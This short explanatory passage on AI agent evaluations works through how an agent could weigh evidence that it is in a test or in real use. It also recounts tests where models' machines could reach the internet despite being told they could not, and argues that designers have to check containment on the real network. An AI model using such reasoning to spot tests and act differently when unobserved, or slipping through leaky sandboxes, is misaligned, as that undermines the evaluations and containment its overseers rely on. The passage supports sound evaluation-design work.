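Evidence about whether a situation is real or a test can be hard to interpret, because designers make tests realistic on purpose. Suppose each of ten independent details appears in 90% of real systems and 60% of tests. Each detail an agent finds multiplies the odds that its situation is real by 1.5, so finding all ten multiplies them by about 58. An agent that starts with a 1% probability that its situation is real should then raise it to about 37%, but it will stay at 1% if it treats every detail as a sign of a well-made test, however many it finds.

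Both better reasoning and a working barrier would have helped in these tests. The statement that there was no internet access described the test as its designers intended it, but the machine the models were using could reach the internet. A chess program stays inside chess because its code can only output moves, whereas a system that can run arbitrary commands stays inside an exercise only if those commands cannot reach anything else. The designer has to check that on the actual network.
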